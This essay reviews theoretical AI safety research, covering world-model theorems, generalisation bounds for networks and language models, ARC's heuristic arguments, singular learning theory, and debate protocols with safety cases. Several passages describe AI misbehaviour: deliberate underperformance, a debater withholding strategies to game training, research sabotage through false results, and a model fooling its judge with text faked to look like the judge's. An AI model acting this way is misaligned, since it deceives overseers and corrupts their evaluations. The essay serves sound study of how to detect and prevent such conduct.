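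The 2024 theorem requires testers to know the agent's utility function. Suppose the agent values a cure by treatment 1 only half as much as a cure by treatment 2, perhaps because of side effects. It will switch where 0.4q = 1 − q, at q = 5/7. A tester who assumes that the agent values all cures equally will conclude that treatment 1 works on 40 per cent of patients with the factor, when the true figure is 80 per cent. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's result about values and biases, the agent's behaviour alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. This is a serious limitation for AI safety, because people may be using the tests to find out what a future system's goals are.

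In the 2025 theorem, the testers choose the goals but have to assume that the agent really pursues them. If a system deliberately performed badly on some goals, it would no longer meet the theorem's premise, and the model that testers extracted could be wrong.

Both theorems also require competence over a very wide range of tasks. The 2024 theorem requires it under interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and no hospital can supply patients for whom a given treatment is certain to fail. As stated, the 2025 theorem requires competence at every goal with up to n sub-goals. Its proof uses only about n goals for each transition probability, but these goals are complicated. For example, ten attempts to pick up a cup can produce 1,024 sequences of successes and failures, and the robot's goal assigns each sequence to one of the two buttons. Cifuentes showed that goals with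 only two permitted sequences are enough. Even so, a realistic environment has far too many states for anyone to test every transition.

It is also hard to check that an agent meets the premise. The failure rate is measured against the best possible agent, whose performance depends on the probabilities that the testers want to discover. If a robot achieves one of the two-button goals half the time, it may be doing as well as possible because the two options were equally likely to work, or it may be choosing at random when one option was certain to work. Testers can measure competence on tasks whose odds they already know, but they then have to assume that it carries over to other tasks.

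Neither theorem shows that the agent represents the model internally. A huge table could list the best action for every history and every goal. Testers could extract an accurate world model from its entries, although the table never predicts anything and would fail Thobani's test for a real model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their title's claim that general agents "contain" world models is therefore true in the sense that a model can be extracted from the agent's policy.

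Experiments can go further for a particular system. Richens and Everitt cite work by Kenneth Li and others on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to match. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation, but it concerns only one network.

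### Selection theorems

Wentworth has proposed a broader research programme of *selection theorems*, which concern the agents favoured by a process such as natural selection, neural network training, or market competition. Many of these theorems replace the process with a criterion, such as having low regret or being impossible to exploit. The coherence theorems and the theorems about world models both do this. Applying such a theorem to a real system also requires evidence that the system's training selects for the criterion. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues the programme with selection theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty.

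Adam Shimi points out that a broader class of environments makes a selection theorem easier to prove but harder to apply. In the treatment example, if testers observe the agent only when 70 per cent of patients have the factor, they see it choose treatment 1 and learn only that 0.7a + 0.3b is at least c. If they can vary the factor's frequency, they get an equation. If they can also make treatments fail, they can work out every cure rate. Each extra kind of environment gives the theorist more information about the agent, but also adds a situation in which a real agent has to perform well before the theorem applies to it.

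Fewer agents can succeed in a larger set of environments, so the ones that do have more in common. This is consistent with the rule that wider classes share fewer properties, because enlarging the set of environments narrows the class of agents. "General agents contain world models" covers fewer agents than its title suggests, because "general" is a demanding premise. Shimi therefore recommends using the smallest set of environments for which the proof still works.

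Shimi also distinguishes theorems about how agents behave from theorems about how they work inside. Safety researchers would like more theorems of the second kind, since an engineer who knew that every capable system had a separate world model could plan to find and inspect it. But some ad hoc design, such as the giant table, can usually match an agent's behavior without sharing its internal structure. Theorists can therefore hope at best to show that *most* of the agents a given training process produces will have that structure. Such a proof would have to account for how training works, for example by showing that training finds agents with that structure more easily than others.

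Theorists may be able to relax the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound was vacuous. The extracted world models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank as 1/√n, the rate the theorem predicts for agents that never fail this badly. If someone could prove a version that requires only good average performance, testers could estimate whether an agent meets the premise by testing it on a random sample of goals drawn with known probabilities.

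## Bounds and proofs for trained neural networks

Statistical learning theory provides *generalisation bounds*, which guarantee with high probability that a system's error rate on new cases will be at most a stated amount higher than its error rate on a random sample from the same population. These theorems apply to any architecture and any training method, so they cover networks that nobody has designed yet.

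### The cost of choosing a network after seeing the data

Suppose someone chooses a network before testing it on m random examples. With probability at least 95 per cent, its true error rate is at most the measured rate plus √(ln 20 / (2m)). For 10,000 examples, this allowance is 1.2 percentage points.

Training is different because it uses the data to choose the network. If one person correctly guesses ten coin tosses, we might be impressed. If 1,000 people guess, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, and we learn nothing about that person's next guess. A bound for a trained network therefore has to allow for every candidate that training might have picked. If C bits are enough to describe any candidate, there are at most 2ᶜ candidates, and the allowance becomes

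√[(C ln 2 + ln 20) / 2m].

With 60,000 examples, it grows like this:

| Bits needed to describe the network | Allowance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 76 |
| 1,000,000 | 240 |

A network with a million parameters takes a million bits to specify even if each parameter can take only two values. Classical bounds measure the size of the class in other ways, but they also grow roughly like the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For a million parameters and 60,000 examples, this is about 4.1, which is vacuous as a bound on the error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that bounds of this type are vacuous on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, even for a small network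 with 72 units in its first layer. Each image has 784 pixels, so that layer alone has 56,448 weights, more than the 55,000 images they used for training.

### Networks that memorise noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether these bounds were just crude and big networks were simpler than their parameter counts suggested. They trained image classifiers on random labels. One network, with about 1.65 million parameters, learned to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten categories. With the true labels, it got every training image and 86 per cent of new ones right. When the labels were random, it still got every training image right, but only 10 per cent of new ones, the same as guessing. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. On a larger dataset, another network learned 95 per cent of more than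 a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples must hold for both true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training error and error on new data was 90 points, so such a bound must allow a gap of at least 90 points, which makes it useless for the network trained on true labels too. Some networks of this size have high error on new data, including some that training finds.

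One response is to distinguish a network's *nominal* capacity, meaning everything it could express, from its *effective* capacity, meaning what training can reach. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this isn't enough, because training that could reach only simple networks would have failed to fit the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that *regularisation*, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, was not the main reason the network generalised. It raised accuracy on new photographs by a few points, but the network generalised fairly well without it.

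### The first informative bounds

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy got below 100 per cent by letting the bound depend on the network that training had found. They used a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, choose a prior over the possible settings of the network's weights.
2. Train the network.
3. Add random noise to the trained weights, as much as possible without causing many mistakes on the training data.
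4. Measure how far the resulting distribution is from the prior. The allowance depends on this distance instead of on the number of weights.

A network that works over a wide range of weights can tolerate more noise, so it stays closer to the prior than one whose weights must be exactly right. Dziugaite and Roy obtained error bounds of between 16 and 22 per cent for networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A network trained on random labels was about 39 times as far from the prior as a similar network trained on true labels, and its bound was a vacuous 135 per cent. The method therefore distinguishes learning from memorising, which the classical bounds couldn't do.

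But the noisy networks' actual error was only about 3 per cent, and Dziugaite and Roy could measure this with an ordinary test on 10,000 images they had held back. The test gives a much better guarantee to someone who has the network and some spare data. Generalisation bounds are more useful for explaining why training works, or when people need all their data for training.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that relying on *uniform convergence* was a deeper problem with most bounds of this period. Uniform convergence limits the gap between measured and true error for every network in a class at once. Researchers hoped to tighten the bounds by shrinking the class to the networks that training finds. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which this approach fails even though every network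 in the smaller class has a tiny true error.

In a simplified version of their argument, each example consists of a clear signal and a lot of random noise. Reversing the noise in every example of a training set S gives a second set S′ that is as likely to be drawn as S. A classifier trained on S fits S's noise slightly, so it misclassifies every example in S′, but it classifies nearly all fresh examples correctly because their noise is unrelated to the noise in S. A uniform bound must hold on S′ for every classifier that training might have produced, including this one. Its measured error on S′ is 100 per cent and its true error is near zero, so the bound must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points.

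They also found that some published bounds got worse with more data. In one experiment, ten times as many examples cut the real error by a factor of about 2.7 but made the bounds nearly five times as large. This happened with small training batches, and the bounds behaved better with larger ones. The theorem concerns particular constructed cases, so other networks may still have useful uniform bounds. But it shows that considering only well-behaved networks doesn't always produce a useful bound.

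### Bounds for language models

This kind of theory seemed hopeless for language models because they have billions of parameters. A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each one from those before it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) returned to counting bits, but gave short descriptions to networks that compress well. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in which a small set of adjustable numbers determined all the weights.

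By their best bound, the smallest version would predict the wrong token at most 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for random guessing. This was the first informative bound for a language model, but the compression damaged the model so much that it often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the normal GPT-2 was still 100 per cent.

Part of the difficulty was that the theorem counted each document as one example. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count tokens instead, which gave them 1.2 trillion examples. They could then use ordinary models with each weight rounded to two bits. Their bound on wrong predictions was 47.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 and 58.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model predicts better,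 but it takes ten times as many bits to describe, which raises the allowance in the formula above from about 6 percentage points to about 20.

However, the new theorem covers only the contexts in the dataset. If someone kept those contexts and redrew the next token for each, the model would do about as well as before. The chat versions of the models also had worse bounds than the originals. Training a model for conversation makes it worse at predicting web text, so this bound can get worse while the model becomes more useful to people.

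*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proves an error bound for models trained on about 20 tokens of data per parameter, the ratio developers use to get the best model for a given computing budget. The bound depends on this ratio, which stays constant as models grow. It also depends on how much a model's errors vary from token to token and how much rounding degrades the model, both of which shrink in larger models. For a typical model, the bound allows about 1.8 nats of extra error, where a nat is a unit of prediction error. A model with an error of 2 nats is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The extra error raises that number to about 45, compared with 50,000 for random guessing.

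Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model absorbs in training, and found that this amount grows more slowly than the amount of data. If this continues, the guarantee will get tighter for models larger than any they tested. This comes closer to a result about future systems than the other bounds do, but it assumes that future models' learning curves will follow the same power law. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why the curves have that shape.

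The newest results mostly find something smaller to describe than the whole network:

- *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features a model uses instead of its weights. For the small GPT-2, it bounds the prediction error at 14.84 bits, just below the 15.62 bits for guessing. With less data for calibration, the bound rises to a vacuous 20.11.
- *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) leaves the weights alone and considers only the choice of prompt. A 20-token prompt takes about 310 bits to describe, but with 100 examples even this gives an allowance of more than 100 points. The paper therefore uses a prior that treats some prompts as more likely than others.
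- Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe only what further training adds to an existing model.

Yuxuan Zhu and his colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They then taught a second copy to imitate the result, adjusting only a small set of numbers and rounding each to one of five values. The theorem's guarantee weakens as more bits are needed to describe the outcome of training, but it doesn't depend on how training found that outcome. Here the description took only a few thousand bits. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the accuracy they measured, and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model.

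This is a strong result, and developers could use it to check that a specialised model hasn't merely memorised its training problems. But nobody has shown that such extreme compression works for much larger models. The proof also requires that the original model was fixed independently of the training problems. That is hard to check when the original model was trained on much of the internet, which may include some of the answers.

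### New data must resemble the old

All the bounds on a network's error across new examples assume that those examples come from the same source as the old ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails when a model moves to a different kind of problem. The replacement they offer requires labelled examples of the new kind and amounts to an ordinary test on those examples.

If no situation is more than w times as common in use as it was in training, the error rate in use is at most w times the error rate in training. With a training error rate of 1 per cent, the bound is 10 per cent when w = 10, and when w = 100 it is 100 per cent, which is vacuous. If the system meets situations that never occurred in training, w is infinite. For the same reason, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem on reward hacking includes a penalty for departing from a base policy.

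*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a model's behaviour in new settings depends on which of the many functions that fit its training data it learns. The CoinRun agent, for instance, would have passed any test on levels with the coin at the end. A reinforcement learning agent also changes its own training data, because it visits different situations as it improves.

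The bounds also concern average error. If a system makes no serious mistakes in 60,000 random trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 1 in 20,000. That rate would be excellent for a spelling checker, but a system that makes a million decisions a day could still make 50 serious mistakes daily. Choosing a better prior does not help, because a sample of this size contains too little information about rarer events.

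### Proving what one network does

Researchers can avoid sampling by proving something from a network's weights. The method may work for many networks, but each proof covers only one. Running the network on every possible input would be such a proof, but a language model has far too many inputs for this, as with Melo and colleagues' checker. A useful proof therefore has to be much shorter than the list of inputs.

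*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, tests whether understanding a network makes shorter proofs possible. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all and get the exact accuracy.

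The researchers shortened the proof by studying how the network works. The network puts the most attention on the largest number and copies that number to its output. A proof can use this to group inputs, for example by considering only the largest number, its closest rival and the number in the last position, and assuming the worst about the rest. That leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, cases. If the network still gives the right answer under the worst assumption, the proof covers every input in the group. Otherwise, the proof has to count the whole group as failures, even if the network gets most of them right.

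Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less accuracy, but the loss was smaller when the proof was based on a more faithful account of how the network works. Researchers can therefore use such proofs to grade explanations of a network. If a short proof based on an explanation guarantees almost no accuracy, the explanation probably leaves out something important.

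The networks had only one layer and lacked several components of a normal language model. Even so, Gross and colleagues couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about how the network copies a number to its output. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never fits the weights perfectly, and a proof must assume that all the leftover errors push in the worst direction. The worst possible total for 100 errors of size 0.1 is 10, but if their directions are unrelated, the total will typically be about 1. The proof can't use the smaller figure because no one has proved that the errors are unrelated. With many layers, the worst-case total soon becomes much larger than everything else.

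### Estimates that new arguments can revise

For this reason, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, proposes giving up proof. In 2022 its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described *heuristic arguments*, which assume that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them.

Suppose a dangerous command gets through only if two safety checks both miss it, and each check misses 1 in 1,000. A proof from these facts alone can show only that at most 1 in 1,000 gets through, because the checks might always fail together. A heuristic argument treats the checks as independent by default, which gives an estimate of 1 in a million. If someone notices that both checks use the same sensor, which fails once in 10,000 commands, the estimate rises to about 1 in 10,000. The first estimate was much more informative than the proof, but it was too low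 by a factor of about 100. A heuristic argument can therefore be trusted only to the extent that people have searched for connections it missed.

According to Shallow Review's *Theory*, an overview of theoretical safety research, the aim is to find such explanations automatically and use them to predict when a new input will cause extreme behaviour. This can work only if the explanations exist, and a network might behave safely for no reason that anyone could write down, even in principle.

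ARC's *no-coincidence conjecture*, which Neyman published in 2025, is a precise version of the hope that this doesn't happen. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a different string of 3n bits. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the probability of having none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so if a circuit has none, there should be a reason.

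The conjecture is that some fast checking program meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit that has no such case, there is a fairly short explanation that the checker accepts.
2. For at least 99 per cent of random circuits, the checker accepts no explanation at all.

The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker is allowed to wrongly accept 1 per cent of circuits. Without this tolerance, the conjecture would imply that every circuit of this kind has a short proof. That would make it far less plausible, because most complexity theorists doubt that problems this hard always have short proofs.

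The scope is very wide because the first condition covers every such circuit, however it came about. But the conjecture is only that an explanation exists, which won't make a system safer unless someone can find it. ARC hopes to find explanations by searching for them while a network trains. Circuits also stand in for neural networks here, so someone would still have to extend the result to them.

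ARC has a more measurable goal for networks. It wants to estimate a network's average behaviour from the weights and an explanation, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. Sampling means running the network on random inputs, and its error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of runs. The benefit would be greatest for rare failures. Measuring a once-in-a-billion failure by sampling would take billions of runs, whereas ARC might be able to calculate its probability directly from a good explanation.

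Progress has been modest so far. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in small language models. One of their methods fitted a probability distribution to values inside the network and used its tail to estimate the probability, and another searched for inputs that caused the rare output. Both beat plain sampling, but the search did better than the method based on the network's internals. In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge to other researchers. One of them uses 432 parameters to find the second-largest of ten numbers, and ARC couldn't yet fully explain how.

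These estimates still require someone to specify which inputs are likely. But they make that assumption easier to vary, since a researcher could recalculate the probability of failure for a new setting without collecting data there.

### Which solution training finds

*Singular learning theory* starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Its main quantity is the *learning coefficient* λ, which measures how quickly the volume of weight settings that fit the data well shrinks as we require a better fit.

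For example, take two parameters a and b between −1 and 1, and call a setting nearly perfect if its loss is at most 0.0001. If the loss is a² + b², only a = b = 0 has zero loss, and about 0.008 per cent of settings are nearly perfect. If the loss is a²b², every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 has zero loss, and about 5.6 per cent are nearly perfect, roughly 700 times as many. The learning coefficient is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. In general, the coefficient is at most half the number of parameters and can be much smaller.

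The statistician Sumio Watanabe proved that, for large n, a model's expected error on new data after n examples is about λ/n. Because λ can be small even when a network has a huge number of parameters, this explains how such a network can generalise well. The theory also predicts that, among solutions that fit the truth equally well, learning increasingly favours those with the smallest λ as data accumulates.

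The theorem makes strong assumptions. Some setting of the network must reproduce the true source of the data exactly, and new data must come from that same source. The learner must also be Bayesian, like AIXI, and weigh all possible settings, whereas real training adjusts one setting step by step. Levine calls the gap between Bayesian learning and real training a central open question.

Researchers have nevertheless applied the theory to real networks by estimating λ near the solution that training has reached. In fairly small networks, the estimate jumps at points in training when new internal structure forms. Researchers have also used related methods to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters. These results are mostly observations of existing networks, not predictions about new ones. UK AISI lists it as an open problem whether such measurements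 can predict changes in a model's abilities or honesty.

Even if real training favours a small λ, the solution it favours may not be the one the designers wanted. In CoinRun, "run to the right" could well have a smaller learning coefficient than "get the coin". Levine proposes a simplified version of the game as a test for theorists. The agent moves along a line, and the coin is at the right-hand end except in a small fraction of training episodes, where its position is random. The problem is to calculate the probability that a trained network will run right when the coin is on the left. For linear policies, the simplest kind, there is already a theorem, and the answer depends on how the designers encode the agent's observations, not on the random starting weights. For ordinary two-layer networks, the problem is open even when each layer is only two units wide.

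## Debate and guarantees that hold in the limit

Nobody can yet predict which solution training will find, so some researchers study the game a system is trained to play. They want a game in which honesty is the best strategy, so that any system that learns to play well answers honestly, whatever its internal structure. The best-developed proposal is *debate*, from *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018).

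In debate, two AIs, Alice and Bob, answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides who gave the most useful true information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each debater has a reason to mention whatever damages the other's case. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the honest side wins when both play well.

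The theorems about debate treat the debaters as black boxes. Irving and colleagues emphasise that debate "does not restrict the structure of the agents". A typical theorem shows that the honest debater has a strategy that wins against every opponent, including opponents nobody has built yet, much as a security proof in cryptography covers every attacker. The other assumptions mostly concern the rules and the judge, which people choose. But unlike a cipher, which stays secure if its attackers are incompetent, debate works only if training produces a debater good enough to expose the lies.

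### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. Alone, the program can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a single AI proposes solutions, the program can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. If two sides debate optimally, and the debate's length grows polynomially with the size of the question, the program can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes.

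Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge makes her divide her total between the numbers below 500,000 and the rest, so at least one of her two figures must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides that figure the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. For numbers of up to 1,000 bits, 1,000 rounds are enough, although there are about 10³⁰¹ of them.

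However, Bob has to know which half is wrong in every round. With the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite, this would take him about 10¹⁵⁰ steps for 1,000-bit numbers. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues say that these arguments "are analogies only". In a small experiment, they also used an image classifier as the judge and showed it six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debating programs chose the pixels.

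### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited computing power caused trouble when people tried debate. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which humans debated physics problems, and a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring RSA-2048. If the dishonest debater divides either range further, the honest debater faces the same problem.

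The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest side's long proof must contain an error somewhere. Checking steps at random doesn't help the judge much, because if one step in a million is wrong, a judge who checks 1,000 of them has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano thought that people could probably learn to recognise the trick with prime factors, but they saw no way to distinguish the misleading physics arguments from honest ones. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions that they have enough of it to verify.

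### Doubly efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing. In its simplest efficient protocol for a task of T steps, some of which require human judgement, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs about T log T steps of computing, which is little more than the task itself takes. The judge's work grows only with log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing.

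*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can settle a debate about the output of a circuit with s logic gates by reading at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a billion gates, that is 33 bits. Bob uses 30 of them to say which gate is wrong, and the other three give that gate's output and inputs. This result assumes all-powerful debaters, but the method is the same.

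Human judgement is less definite than a logic gate. Suppose Alice, reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. Under the 2023 protocol for uncertain judgements, she has to estimate what share of people would agree, say three-quarters. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with her estimate. The theorem requires that small errors in these estimates don't add up to a large one. If each estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by no more than K points. The number of human judgements needed is then proportional to K², however long the task is.

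But a constant number of human answers can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the paper's protocol imply about 20 million answers about the one disputed step, though a more careful proof could presumably reduce this greatly. The theorem guarantees the correct side only a 60 per cent chance of winning, but a majority vote over 101 independent debates raises this to about 98 per cent.

The paper's authors also checked a version of this theorem, with slightly different constants, in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), Irving calls it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it can't show that a real AI meets them.

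The most demanding premise is that the honest debater can write out a complete argument that people could check in full if they had time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that even when an AI reaches its answer through a short computation, an argument that people can judge may be far too long to produce. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar protocols with only one AI, which would remove the need for a competent opponent.

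### Letting Bob be unsure

To deal with longer arguments, the debaters have to explore only part of them, which brings back the problem of hidden errors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore stopped requiring Bob to find the error:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true.
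2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She then breaks that subclaim down in turn.
4. When they reach claims simple enough for people to judge, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

Alice wins points in proportion to Bob's error if she gets the direction of the error right, and loses points if she gets the direction wrong. Before the last round, Bob's error is the mismatch between his probability for a claim and his probabilities for its subclaims.

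Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the error from Bob doesn't help her if she can't find it either.

However, Bob could also give low probabilities to the subclaims of a good argument. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If a proof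 needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error at each step could add up to certain failure.

If no stable argument exists, Alice loses even when she is right. This makes the protocol less useful but no less safe, since the proof that Alice can't gain from dishonesty doesn't depend on stability. Critics replied that the protocol therefore doesn't solve the original examples. Barnes and Christiano wanted to distinguish long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and this protocol rejects both if they are unstable.

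The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also requires Bob to know roughly what she knows. The proof constructs Bob by playing Alice against herself many times, so it doesn't cover an Alice who is a much stronger or very different model. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors later found and fixed the mistake, which a check in Lean would have exposed.

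### What a safety case would need

These theorems describe the best strategies in a game, so concluding that a particular AI is safe requires connecting the game to that AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through this connection for the UK AI Security Institute. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the system is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The AI works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre.

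Their argument depends on several conditions:

| Condition | Evidence that would support it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers win when both sides play their best | A theorem about the debate protocol | Proved, under the theorem's assumptions |
| Honest arguments are stable | None given | Assumed |
| Training settles down | Shrinking gains, reasonable-looking answers | Testable |
| It settles on the best strategies | A guarantee that the AI explored enough | Assumed, with no known method |
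| People don't make systematic errors as judges | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Partly testable |
| A model that stands in for human judges is accurate | Tests of whether it could deceive people | Partly testable |
| Honesty doesn't decline in use | Continued training on real tasks | Depends on the set-up |
| Occasional errors do little harm | Analysis of what the AI could do | Depends on the setting |

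The exploration condition is the biggest gap. An AI might deliberately avoid trying some strategies so that training never rewards them. For instance, a debater might withhold a strong counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn of it. Training would then appear to have settled even though a better strategy existed. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether Alice is doing this by training Bob further while keeping her fixed. If her reward doesn't fall much, this is evidence that she wasn't holding back, since even a better-trained opponent couldn't exploit her play. But the test works only if Bob doesn't hold back during the extra training.

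Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but systematic ones don't. If people tend to believe confident claims, Alice can learn to choose subclaims that exploit this. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could tolerate a judge who answers some questions wrongly.

The last condition is that no small number of mistakes can cause a disaster. Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, or ten errors per run on average, and that sabotaging a paper would take 50 bad actions. If the errors are independent, 50 in one run will practically never happen. But an AI that makes no errors in four runs out of five and 50 in the fifth has the same average. So besides a bound on the average error rate, the developers need a reason to think that errors don't cluster.

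Buhl and colleagues say that the overall argument is weak with current techniques, and present it as a way to find out which research is missing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of work for departing from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers are meant to use a safety case throughout a system's life. Honest answers may also not be enough, because an honest debater can still reveal information that it shouldn't, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out.

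### Tests of the judge and the training

Recent experiments bear on two of these conditions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. The five experiments included 507 human participants, about half of whom began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3 per cent.

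The results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that such differences arise partly because debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

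People could overcome false beliefs, which is encouraging, but a judge who is wrong 42 per cent of the time is far less reliable than the judge in the theorems. These debaters also hadn't trained to win, and a trained debater would have more opportunity to discover what persuades a judge regardless of the truth.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the debaters. Alice, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved mathematics problems, Bob criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's answer was right. Without Bob, Alice soon learned to trick the judge. Well before training ended, nearly all of Alice's solutions contained text made to look as if it came from the judge or a critic. With Bob, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer. Alice's own accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with Bob, 72.6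 per cent without Bob, and 77.3 per cent when trained on the correct answers.

Zachary Kenton and his colleagues also looked for signs that training had reached an equilibrium by making each debater play against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Both debaters improved at first and then stopped improving, and they didn't cycle through tricks that each defeated the last. This is some evidence that training can stabilize. But it doesn't show that the debaters had found the best strategies, and some of Bob's habits, such as quibbling over the wording of problems, suggest that they hadn't.

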